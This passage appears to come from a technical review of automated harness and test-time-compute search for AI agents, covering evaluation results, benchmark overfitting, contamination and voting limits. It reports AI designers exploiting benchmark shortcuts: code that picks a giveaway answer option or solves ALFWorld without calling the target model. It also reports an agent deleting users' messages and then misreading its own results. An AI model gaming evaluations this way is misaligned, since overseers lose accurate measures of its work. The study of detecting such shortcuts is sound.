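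*Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) provides cleaner evidence of transfer between models. With libraries of small programs learned by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outperformed a basic tool-using agent on all five tasks, by 10.7 to 32.8 percentage points.

New tasks may not require reusing whole programs. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, observe that good workflows tend to take only a few forms. Searches converge on sampling several solutions and checking them for mathematics, and on running the code and retrying after errors for programming. Their system, SWIFT, extracts design rules from earlier searches and writes a workflow for a new task in a single model call, for less than a cent. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 85.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow and 77.9% for a single direct answer. The AFlow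 figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

Du and colleagues also replaced the names of all the building blocks in the example workflows with random strings. SWIFT kept more than 93% of its average performance. They take this as evidence that the examples mainly transfer structure, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because a single direct answer reaches 91% of SWIFT's score.

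*Credo* (Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel, 2026) breaks up harnesses found by Meta-Harness into steps, decision rules and prompts. Parts that could work on similar tasks go into a shared catalog, while parts that fit only one dataset stay in the record of the original harness. Claude Opus 4.7 then assembles a harness for a new task from the shared parts for about $2.50, compared with $43 to $72 for a search, not counting the cost of the original searches. The paper tests two versions, one with parts from a single source task and one with parts from all the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that differ in style or content from those used in the search.

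| Source and new task | Task description only | With reused parts (two versions) | Search on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal to financial documents | 15.7 | 28.3, 28.2 | 27.7 |
| Financial to legal documents | 43.4 | 66.3, 64.6 | 73.4 |
| Mixed reasoning to mathematics | 39.6 | 44.6, 45.4 | 37 |
| Mathematics to mixed reasoning | 43.3 | 38.7, 34.9 | 47 |

Reuse works well for finding information in documents. Results on reasoning are mixed, partly because spending levels carry over along with the rules. The harness built from the mathematics rules cost one-fifth to one-seventh as much as the one written from the task description alone, but it was less accurate.

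### Controllers for individual users

AutoTTS weighs accuracy against token use, but users may also care how long they wait. PersonTTS, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, searches for a controller that meets a user's minimum accuracy, maximum latency and maximum cost. It uses the same kind of replay as AutoTTS, with additional choices of model and refinement.

Each evaluation run covers the whole question set, with the stored branches in a random order. Accuracy and cost are averages over the questions, and latency is the time taken on the slowest question. The joint satisfaction rate, or JSR, is

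JSR = (runs that meet all three limits) / (all runs)

over 1,000 runs. Meeting each limit often is not enough. A controller that meets each one in 90% of runs can have a JSR anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether the failures coincide.

The users are simulated. For each benchmark, Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 sets of limits and ran a separate search for each set to build a bank of experience. They then tested whether PersonTTS could reuse this experience for 20 new users, with five new candidates per user.

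The first is retrieval, in which the software compares users by their accuracy limit and the logarithms of their latency and cost limits, with each measure standardized so that none dominates. Using logarithms means that doubling a time limit counts the same at ten seconds as at a hundred. The search starts from the most similar earlier user's controller but runs it again under the new limits, because they may change how it acts.

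The second is the Guide, a document of lessons that an agent drew from earlier successes and failures. It advises the designer, for example, to allow longer branches if accuracy is too low and many branches are still running at the cutoff. It also warns against simply fixing the limit with the lowest pass rate, because different runs may fail for different reasons.

The table gives the JSR in percent, averaged over the 20 new users.

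| Procedure | AIME 2024–25 (search) | AIME 2026 (held out) | HMMT 2024 (search) | HMMT 2025 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ESC | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Parallel-Probe with refinement | 10.2 | 9.4 | 19.3 | 11.5 |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PersonTTS, no reuse | 85.6 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| PersonTTS, retrieval only | 95.1 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 74.0 |
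| PersonTTS, Guide only | 96.5 | 83.5 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| PersonTTS, both | 96.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 77.3 |

AutoTTS scores so low mainly because Zheng, Liu and colleagues built it for a different target. Its objective has no term for latency, although a single slow question can make a whole run fail. It also receives only β, not the user's limits. At a fixed β, its accuracy, latency and cost are roughly the same for everyone, so it satisfies only the users whose limits allow that combination. It would get a JSR of 35.5%, for example, by always satisfying about seven of the 20 users. PersonTTS runs a separate search for each user and selects directly for JSR.

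The table is therefore good evidence that it helps to search on the measure that matters, but not that PersonTTS is better at searching. It also lacks an obvious baseline. Wang, Liu and colleagues had already run 1,260 fixed combinations of model, width, depth and refinement to set the range of limits, and they could have picked the best of these for each user without a designer.

Reuse adds less than changing the target does, and most of its benefit comes from the Guide. With the Guide alone, a search cost $6.64 on AIME and $7.87 on HMMT, compared with $10.30 and $12.34 without reuse, and took a little over half as long. Adding retrieval raised the cost again and changed the held-out scores by less than two points. The Guide draws on 200 earlier searches. If each cost as much as a search without reuse, the total was about $2,300, which the savings would cover after roughly 560 new users.

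A larger bank doesn't always help. As the bank grew from 20 to 60 to 100 past controllers, the held-out JSR on AIME rose from 80.3% to 81.4% to 83.9%. On HMMT it fell from 86.1% to 85.9% to 77.3%, even though the score on the search problems rose. Retrieving a closer match may favor controllers that fit the search problems too closely, but the evidence is weak. Each of the 20 users counts for 5 points, so the fall amounts to fewer than two users, and the result for 100 controllers comes from only one bank.

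Controllers are also quite specific to the contest they were searched on. Without a new search, the best-matched controllers from AIME reached 25.1% on HMMT 2025, and those from HMMT reached 43.0% on AIME 2026. Both scores beat the other baselines but fall far below those from searching on the target contest itself.

Written advice is not always as useful as the Guide. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes passing strategies, mostly from Claude Opus 4.6, to three weaker agents. Written guidance did not help them, but a small library of helper code substantially improved two of the three. The designer in PersonTTS is Opus 4.6 itself, which may be better than those agents at turning general advice into code.

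### Choosing the next step while answering

A model can also control its own computation while answering a question, with no earlier search. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) uses one model as an orchestrator that repeatedly decides whether to request another independent solution or stop and write the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised accuracy from 48% to 56% on a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. Self-refinement for a fixed number of rounds scored 58% but used many more model calls.

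Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, give the orchestrator more options. It never solves the problem itself, but sends work to fresh copies of the same model through three actions:

- **Discover** asks for a new solution using an approach that the orchestrator specifies.
- **Compare** passes several existing solutions to a worker, which writes a new answer after checking where they disagree.
- **Accept** proposes a final answer and has a verifier try to refute it. If the verifier fails, the run ends. Otherwise its own answer joins the list of candidates and the work continues.

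The orchestrator can make 20 worker calls, and the count resets each time the verifier successfully challenges an answer. The fifth proposed answer is final and isn't checked, which prevents endless disputes.

Meng and Zhang tested the procedures on 50 problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 50 from LiveCodeBench (LCB), a set of contest programming problems, with three runs per problem. They set the other procedures to cost about as much as ODSA, except the single attempt, which is 9 to 22 times cheaper. The table gives accuracy in percent.

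| Procedure | HLE, Gemma 4 31B | HLE, GPT-OSS-120B | HLE, DeepSeek V4 Flash | LCB, Gemma 4 31B | LCB, GPT-OSS-120B | LCB, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Repeated self-refinement | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 |
| Majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 | – | – | – |
| Model picks the best | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
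| Model combines all (GSA) | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 |

ODSA is never far behind the best procedure and scores 9.0 points higher on average than a single attempt. GSA, a fixed procedure that samples several solutions and has the model write one answer from all of them, scores 7.4 points higher. Each benchmark has 50 problems, so one problem is worth 2 points, and the 1.6-point difference between ODSA and GSA is weak evidence that deciding at run time helps.

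Meng and Zhang attribute ODSA's gains to conversion, the rate at which a procedure returns a correct answer when at least one of its candidates is correct. ODSA's conversion on HLE was about 81%, higher than that of any other procedure. Dividing accuracy by conversion gives coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. ODSA's coverage is about 75% with Gemma, 62% with GPT-OSS and 92% with DeepSeek, compared with about 84%, 76% and 95% for majority voting. ODSA is better than majority voting at choosing among its candidates but less likely to have a correct one, even though the orchestrator asks for different approaches. Removing the orchestrator's directions about which approach to take raised GPT-OSS's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 3.3, so these directions may be harmful for some models.

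Unlike searching beforehand, deciding at run time needs no search set with known answers and works immediately on a new kind of question. An ODSA orchestrator also reads summaries of the reasoning, so it can respond to a doubtful step, which an AutoTTS controller cannot do. However, the orchestrator must spend compute on its decisions again for every question, and it carries nothing over to the next. Its compute use is harder to predict, and there is no finished program for a reviewer to check before use. People also still design much of the strategy through the orchestrator's prompt, which includes instructions to explore widely first and guidance on how much to trust each kind of evidence.

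Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *FlowBank*. They noticed that workflows AFlow had found but not selected often solved questions that the selected one missed. FlowBank steers its search toward such questions, keeps a small set of workflows that complement each other, and trains a small neural network to pick one for each new question. Its average score on five benchmarks was 4.26% higher (relative) than the best automated alternative's, at a competitive cost. The network picks a workflow before work on the question begins, so it cannot switch to another if the first attempt goes badly.

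## Overfitting to the benchmark

A search keeps whatever raises its score, but a score can rise without the procedure getting better. The winning procedure may have been lucky on the search questions, it may rely on a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark, or one of the models may have seen the questions in training. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark corrects for luck but often doesn't reveal the other two problems.

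### Selection luck

Suppose a search produces 50 candidate procedures, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and scores each one on 100 questions. The standard error of a single score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore score about 84.7%, 9.7 points above its true accuracy, even though the search has found no better procedure.

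The real excess is usually smaller, because the candidates answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the winner's lead over the average candidate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The lead is 6.9 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.4 points at 0.8.

Adding questions helps more than testing fewer candidates. With independent errors, testing 10 candidates instead of 50 reduces the excess from 9.7 points to 6.7, while using 400 questions instead of 100 reduces it to 4.9.

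Searching can still find a better procedure, even though luck inflates the winner's score. If the candidates' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the winner scores about 13.8 points above the average, and on average half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy.

Strategist is close to this example, since it picks from 50 candidates on up to 100 hidden questions. Across 30 benchmarks, Lu, Xu and colleagues found that its choices beat the hand-written baselines by 4.3 points on the hidden questions but by only 0.7 on the test questions. The baselines' scores differed by 0.5 points between the two sets, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the drop. The 3.6-point drop is well below 9.7 points, partly because Strategist returns the baseline unless a candidate also beats it on a second set of questions.

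Most of this luck seems to come from the final choice among candidates rather than from how the designer writes them. In each round, the candidates' average accuracy differed by only 1.2 to 2.5 points between the questions the designer could study and the hidden ones, and this gap did not widen over the ten rounds.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models improve harnesses, found a similar pattern. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on the test questions than the best validation score from the search. If selection did not favor lucky validation scores and the two sets were equally difficult, this would happen in about half the runs, or 81. Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether selection or a mismatch between the two sets caused the drops. With only four tasks, one unusually hard test set could account for many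 of the 115 cases. Running an unmodified off-the-shelf harness on both sets would help separate the two causes. Nobody chose that harness for its validation score, so any consistent drop would come from the questions.

### Shortcuts that pass a held-out test

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A harness that recognizes a question's ID and opens a known document is using a task-specific shortcut, which is useless on a new question. A benchmark-wide shortcut, such as always looking first where the benchmark tends to put the evidence, works just as well on held-out questions because they come in the same format.

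LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, provides a particularly clear case. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option is the statement that another option is correct but "a stronger result can be proven", and this statement is the right answer all 21 times. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran three search systems on this benchmark: Meta-Harness, SkillOpt (which edits only a document of instructions) and AHE (which edits prompts, tools and memory). Meta-Harness wrote code that selects the "stronger result" option without calling the target model, and the other two wrote instructions that favor it.

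The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always correct there too. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as the target model, the Meta-Harness program got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71. A normal held-out test would show 60% accuracy without revealing the problem.

Harness-Delta Attribution divides the gain on the search set into three parts, using two extra versions of the system. One is the starting harness with as much computation as the new harness uses, for example through repeated runs and a vote. The other is the new harness with its shortcuts switched off. If S is the score on the search set, then

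extra computation = S(start, matched computation) − S(start)

overfitting = S(new) − S(new, shortcuts off)

remainder = S(new, shortcuts off) − S(start, matched computation)

An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a human reviewer checks its decisions. Any shortcut they miss stays in the remainder, so Ding and colleagues treat the measured overfitting share as a lower bound on the true share, and the remainder as an upper bound on real improvement. This assumes that everything the agent switches off is a shortcut, which is partly a matter of judgment.

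They tested 25 combinations of search system, benchmark and target model, and 21 had a statistically significant gain. The table averages their results by benchmark and gives each part as a percentage of the gain.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
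| CREATE (many varied answers to one prompt) | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |
| All | 21 | 54 | 14 | 32 |

The overall figure of 54% for overfitting depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 combinations. Giving the four benchmarks equal weight reduces overfitting to 44% and raises extra computation to 22%. The differences between benchmarks are more informative than either average. A search exploits shortcuts when a benchmark has them, but on software repair it mostly had to use other methods.

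One harness for SWE-bench Verified included both a generally useful change and one fitted to the benchmark. It told the model when an edit command had not changed any file, which is useful in almost any programming task. It also warned against patches that added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more, because successful repairs in the search set were usually short. Ding and colleagues attribute 23% of the harness's gain to this rule about patch size, which could discourage correct repairs in other tasks.

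The remainder can still include luck in selecting the harness. The significance test compares the new harness with the starting one on the search set, but doesn't correct for the search having picked the best of many candidates on that same set. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses with a remainder of 100% had gained four and six tasks out of 48, but both did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks. The Meta-Harness programs for two weaker models did carry over to held-out tasks.

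### When the designer already knows the benchmark

In ALFWorld, an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to find, clean, heat or move objects. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the designer, wrote a 503-line program for Qwen3.5-0.8B that completed all 50 search games. The program never calls Qwen3.5-0.8B and instead uses a list of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for each type of task.

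This program also completed 93.3% of the held-out games, even though they include three types of task absent from the search set. The program has a recipe for one of these, cooling an object. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus wrote prior knowledge of this fairly famous benchmark into the harness. Some of the rules, such as using a fridge to cool things, could also come from common sense.

This program might satisfy someone who only wants to solve ALFWorld, because it takes little compute and nearly always works. But it does not show a better way to run Qwen3.5-0.8B, since replacing that model with any other would leave the score unchanged. The good held-out score makes the result look more general than it is. Counting how often a new harness calls the target model is a simple way to check for this problem.

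AutoTTS leaves far less room for overfitting because its controllers receive only answers and completion signals, but they can still fit the typical length of reasoning on a contest. The token savings on GPQA-Diamond, where branches are about half as long, suggest that fitting that length was not the main source of the gain.

### Changing the benchmark without changing the questions

Reading the code only reveals shortcuts that a reviewer can recognize. Zhu and colleagues instead have a second agent, the Challenger, change how the benchmark presents its tasks. The Challenger may move documents or reorder the fields in a tool's output, while the questions, answers and scoring stay the same. Automatic checks reject changes that would alter the task itself. If a harness loses much of its gain over the starting harness after such a change, it was probably relying on the old format.

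Their search method, CHASE, uses these changes as constraints. When a test on fresh questions confirms that a change removes part of the gain, CHASE adds the altered benchmark to a list. Later harnesses must keep nearly all of their gain on every version in the list, with a tolerance of 5 points in the OfficeQA experiment.

OfficeQA is a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. In its files, 95.2% of the lines that give a unit, such as millions of dollars, come directly before a table. A harness could learn to look there, although the questions can be answered without the unit being in that position. On the search questions, the first new harness scored 8.2 points above the starting harness with the original format of the search results, but 5.1 points below it after the Challenger changed that format.

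The next table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a search method that already filters its edits with held-out questions. It shows each method's gain over the starting harness, in percentage points, on questions reserved for the final test.

| Benchmark | Final tasks | HarnessEvolve, original | HarnessEvolve, altered | CHASE, original | CHASE, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
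| SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The most convincing result comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks that Zhu and colleagues built with known shortcuts they could remove. Without the shortcuts, HarnessEvolve's gain mostly disappeared and CHASE's grew. The starting harness's score also fell from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the target model was exploiting the shortcuts before any search began. The experiment shows that a harness can do well on held-out questions by exploiting a shortcut found throughout the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in real benchmarks.

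The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.8 points equals five runs out of 105. The large reversal on the search questions did not recur on OfficeQA's final questions, where neither method lost any of its gain, because the new format hurt the starting harness more.

### Problems the models may have seen in training

Contamination means that test problems were in a model's training data. A common check is to give the model the first part of a problem and see whether it reproduces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the first 60% of each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word.

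| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so the zeros in the last column are expected. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six AIME 2024 problems, which is good evidence that its training data included at least some of that contest.

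AutoTTS uses the newer Qwen3 models, for which the evidence is mixed. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) repeated the test on seven models and compared each with models from other families, because any model can guess a short, predictable ending such as "Find m+n". By this stricter measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed specific recall of 11.4% of MATH-500, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.4% for a version of Qwen3-4B. Neither Qwen3 model exactly completed any AIME 2025 or 2026 problem when given the first 60% of it.

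Anand points out that a negative result is only weak evidence that a model is clean. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the tested models, completed only 2.6% of MATH-500, but it is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed more than half. The further-trained model may have kept some benefit from the problems after losing the ability to recite them.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes to a different conclusion about Qwen3. It gives Qwen3-4B a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, compared with about 14.8% for the older and smaller Pythia-1.4B. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 51.2%, although Wu and colleagues found little exact recall in a larger Llama model. The two kinds of test evidently measure different things, and neither shows conclusively how much Qwen3 has memorized.

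The main concern for AutoTTS is its search set, AIME 2024. Qwen2.5 had seen part of it, and Anand did not test Qwen3 on it. The held-out set, AIME 2025, also predates Qwen3, and similar versions of several of its problems were online before the contest. All the procedures use the same stored branches, so contamination would raise the accuracy of every one and should affect comparisons between them less than their absolute scores.

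Memorization could still distort the token savings. If a model has memorized an answer, its branches may agree early, and a controller can stop early at little risk. On an unfamiliar problem, the same rule might stop too soon. Running the frozen AutoTTS controller on AIME 2026, which is newer than all the Qwen3 models Anand tested, would be a better check of both accuracy and savings. The PersonTTS study ran it on that contest but reported only how often it met users' combined limits on accuracy, time and cost.

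The designer's training data may also contain the benchmark problems. This matters little for an AutoTTS controller, but in a search over whole programs the designer can write information about the problems into the harness, as in ALFWorld. Choosing a target model whose training set doesn't contain the problems won't prevent this.

### Separate splits and newer tasks

The usual remedy for selection luck is to choose the winner on a separate validation set, as Strategist does with its hidden questions, and keep the test set for the end. Ding and colleagues tested this in 16 Meta-Harness searches by comparing the harness that scored best on the search set with the one that scored best on a validation set. Choosing by validation score raised average held-out performance by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It helped in ten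 searches and hurt in six. Validation could hardly have helped much on LiveMath, because the validation questions there contain the same giveaway option.

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses newer tasks and limits the feedback the designer gets from validation. The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real software problems. The designer reads full traces from 110 training tasks. For the 50 validation tasks, it receives only accuracy figures, error counts and the identifiers of tasks that its last edit fixed or broke. The final tests use 108 Python tasks released in March 2026 and 107 tasks released in July, only 20 of them in Python.

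In this study, the harness with the best validation score matched or beat the last harness written on the March tasks in 15 of 18 searches. It scored up to 6.8 points higher and never more than 1.6 points lower.

VERSE is an addition to existing search systems. It lets the designer test a draft edit on training tasks before submitting it, replay old failures to find their cause, and revise its own tools between rounds. The table shows how many percentage points higher the selected harness scored than the starting harness, with and without VERSE.

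| Search system | March, alone | March, with VERSE | July, alone | July, with VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 5.2 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| AHE | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Self-Harness | −4.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| HarnessX | −1.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 10.3 |

With VERSE, all four systems improved on the starting harness in both tests. The gains were larger on the July tasks, even though most of those tasks are in languages that the search never used. Shortcuts specific to the training tasks are unlikely to explain these larger gains.

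The systems without VERSE had the same splits and limited feedback, yet most of them gained little or nothing. Separate splits and newer tasks are therefore better at revealing overfitting than at preventing it. The July tasks differ from the earlier ones in both age and language, so either difference could explain why Meta-Harness's gain fell from 5.2 points to 1.2.

Each row is based on one search per version, and the differences are quite noisy. HarnessX alone, for example, selected the unmodified starting harness, so its −1.2 comes entirely from rerunning the same program. A gain of 10 points is stronger evidence than a gain of 1 or 2, but repeated searches are needed to show how reliably VERSE produces it.

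Testing edits beforehand could help because the designer seems to predict their effects poorly. In the logs, it named the failing training tasks it expected each edit to fix, and only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. Across the 18 searches, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that recurred on a second run. Half of all changes did not recur, so a designer that relies on single results will often draw the wrong conclusion. VERSE therefore counts a task as fixed only after it passes twice.

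### Mixing benchmarks

Another approach is to search on several benchmarks at once, so that a rule that improves performance on one but lowers it on the others is less likely to be kept. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used five benchmarks, covering terminal commands, general assistance, office documents, banking support and software repair. Each of five rounds used 12 new training tasks from every benchmark. One model both solved the tasks and rewrote the harness, which began as a 49-line program. Xu also limited how many lines each round could add, after the harness had accumulated rules for individual tasks in early trials without a limit.

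On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the average score changed as follows.

| Model | Change from the starting harness (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

Xu ran the whole search three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and few other studies have repeated their searches. The final harnesses averaged 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2%, so the gain does not depend on one lucky search. They also performed about as well as Codex, the harness OpenAI's engineers built for the same model.

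GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that the search had not used. Nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed set of documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness passed on the full output of every command and crashed when outputs were very long, so the new one shortened them. This change is a real and general improvement, but it fixes a basic defect that most established harnesses don't have. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

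Xu did not run the same search on one benchmark at a time, so it is unknown how much mixing benchmarks contributed. There is a hint in a later stage, where GPT-5.6 Sol continued for two rounds on a single new benchmark, Claw-Eval, with a few old tasks mixed in. Its score there rose by 2.5 points, but its average on the original five fell by 2.7. Much of the drop came from one new rule that made a category of assistant tasks impossible, and none of the old tasks replayed in that round happened to be from that category.

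Xu's method also avoids selection luck, because it accepts each new harness that runs and keeps the last one rather than the highest-scoring one. The drawback is that nothing rejects a harmful edit. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote code that deleted old messages, including the user's requests, to save space. When the tasks then took longer, Luna attributed this to the model repeating itself and made the code delete even more. The problem appeared in the results from the five benchmarks round after round, but Luna misread them, and the method didn't use a validation score to reject the edits.

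## Better procedures or more attempts

Searching for a better procedure uses computation that could have gone into more attempts at the questions. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much a procedure can improve a model's results without changing its weights.

### The limits of choosing among attempts

Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, is written pass@k when there are k attempts. If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k is right is

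1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time therefore has a coverage of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% at five attempts.

Coverage is the upper limit on accuracy for every procedure that submits one of the attempts, because no selection rule can choose a right answer if none of the attempts has one. This limit applies to all the voting procedures and the AutoTTS controllers, although for a controller that probes, the provisional answers also count as attempts.

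Voting can fall far short of coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right. Suppose that 30% of attempts at a question are right, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% are scattered over many different wrong answers. A vote over five attempts, with ties broken at random, is right about 36% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt, because the right answer often leads by luck in a small sample. With 64 attempts the vote is right about 17% of the time, and with 256 about 3%, while coverage is practically 100%. If all the wrong answers were scattered instead, more attempts would make the vote almost certain to be right, even though each attempt has a 70% chance of being wrong.

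*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly a vote settles. If there are m possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by a margin δ, a vote over k attempts returns the most likely answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) × exp(−kδ²/2)

With ten possible answers and a margin of 50 percentage points, 42 attempts guarantee at least a 95% chance that the vote settles on the most likely answer. With a margin of 10 points, the bound requires 1,039 attempts. The bound is quite cautious. In the example above, which also has a margin of 10 points, the most likely answer is wrong, and the vote settles on it about 97% of the time after 256 attempts.

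The gap between coverage and voting is large in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting leveled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones where right answers were a minority and the errors were scattered. For Llama-3-8B on grade-school word problems, coverage reached 100% with 10,000 attempts, and voting reached 87%. With that many attempts, coverage probably includes some lucky guesses, because the answers are short.

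The formula for coverage applies to one question at a time. If a model scores 30% on a benchmark because it gets half the questions right 60% of the time and never gets the other half right, five attempts at each question cover only 49% of the benchmark's questions.

### Changing the attempts

The ceiling is specific to one way of generating attempts. Giving the model tools, retrieved documents, a new prompt or a chance to revise an earlier answer changes what it writes, so the old coverage figure no longer applies. For example, the harness that Meta-Harness found for predicting criminal charges worked mainly by adding information to the prompt.

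*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared a tool-using model with a text-only one on Omni-MATH-512, a set of competition problems. The tool-using model solved 68.7% of the problems within eight attempts, while the text-only model solved 68.4% within 256. These are two separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

An attempt with tools or several rounds of revision usually costs more, so the fair comparison is with several plain attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this. If a procedure succeeds with probability p at a cost of c dollars, a budget of C dollars pays for C/c attempts, and they all fail with probability (1 − p)^(C/c). For a large budget, the best procedure is therefore the one with the highest value of

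−ln(1 − p) / c

A procedure that succeeds 30% of the time for 10 cents scores 3.6 on this measure, and one that succeeds 60% of the time for 30 cents scores 3.1. Running the first procedure three times also costs 30 cents and gives a 66% chance of at least one success. In the study's experiments, repeated single calls consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than agents did.

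The measure assumes that there is a way to check whether an answer is correct, such as a set of tests. Without one, extra attempts help only to the extent that the rule for choosing among them picks a correct answer.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

Studies of harness search usually compare a new harness with the old one and ignore what else the search budget could have bought. Harness-Delta Attribution corrects for the computation that a finished harness uses, but not for the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, include the attempts made during the search. They gave four methods a matched budget of five attempts per task:

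- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and submits one of them.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the starting harness, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- **Harness evolution** tries every task once per round. Between rounds, a designer reads summaries of the attempts and rewrites one harness shared by all the tasks.
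- **Harness scaling** rewrites the harness separately for each task, based on the last attempt at that task.

Wang and colleagues used AHE for harness evolution, but switched off its search for outside harnesses because it can import ones that other people have already tuned to the benchmark. The budget leaves out harness editing, which they describe as very small compared with an attempt. Counting it would only make harness evolution look worse.

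The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has the same 89 command-line tasks as the version used for Meta-Harness, with 28 of them repaired. The starting harness gave the agent only a command line. Each model also acted as its own designer. The table shows the percentage of tasks, averaged over two runs, that the agent solved without access to the tests that decide whether a task is complete.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
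|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

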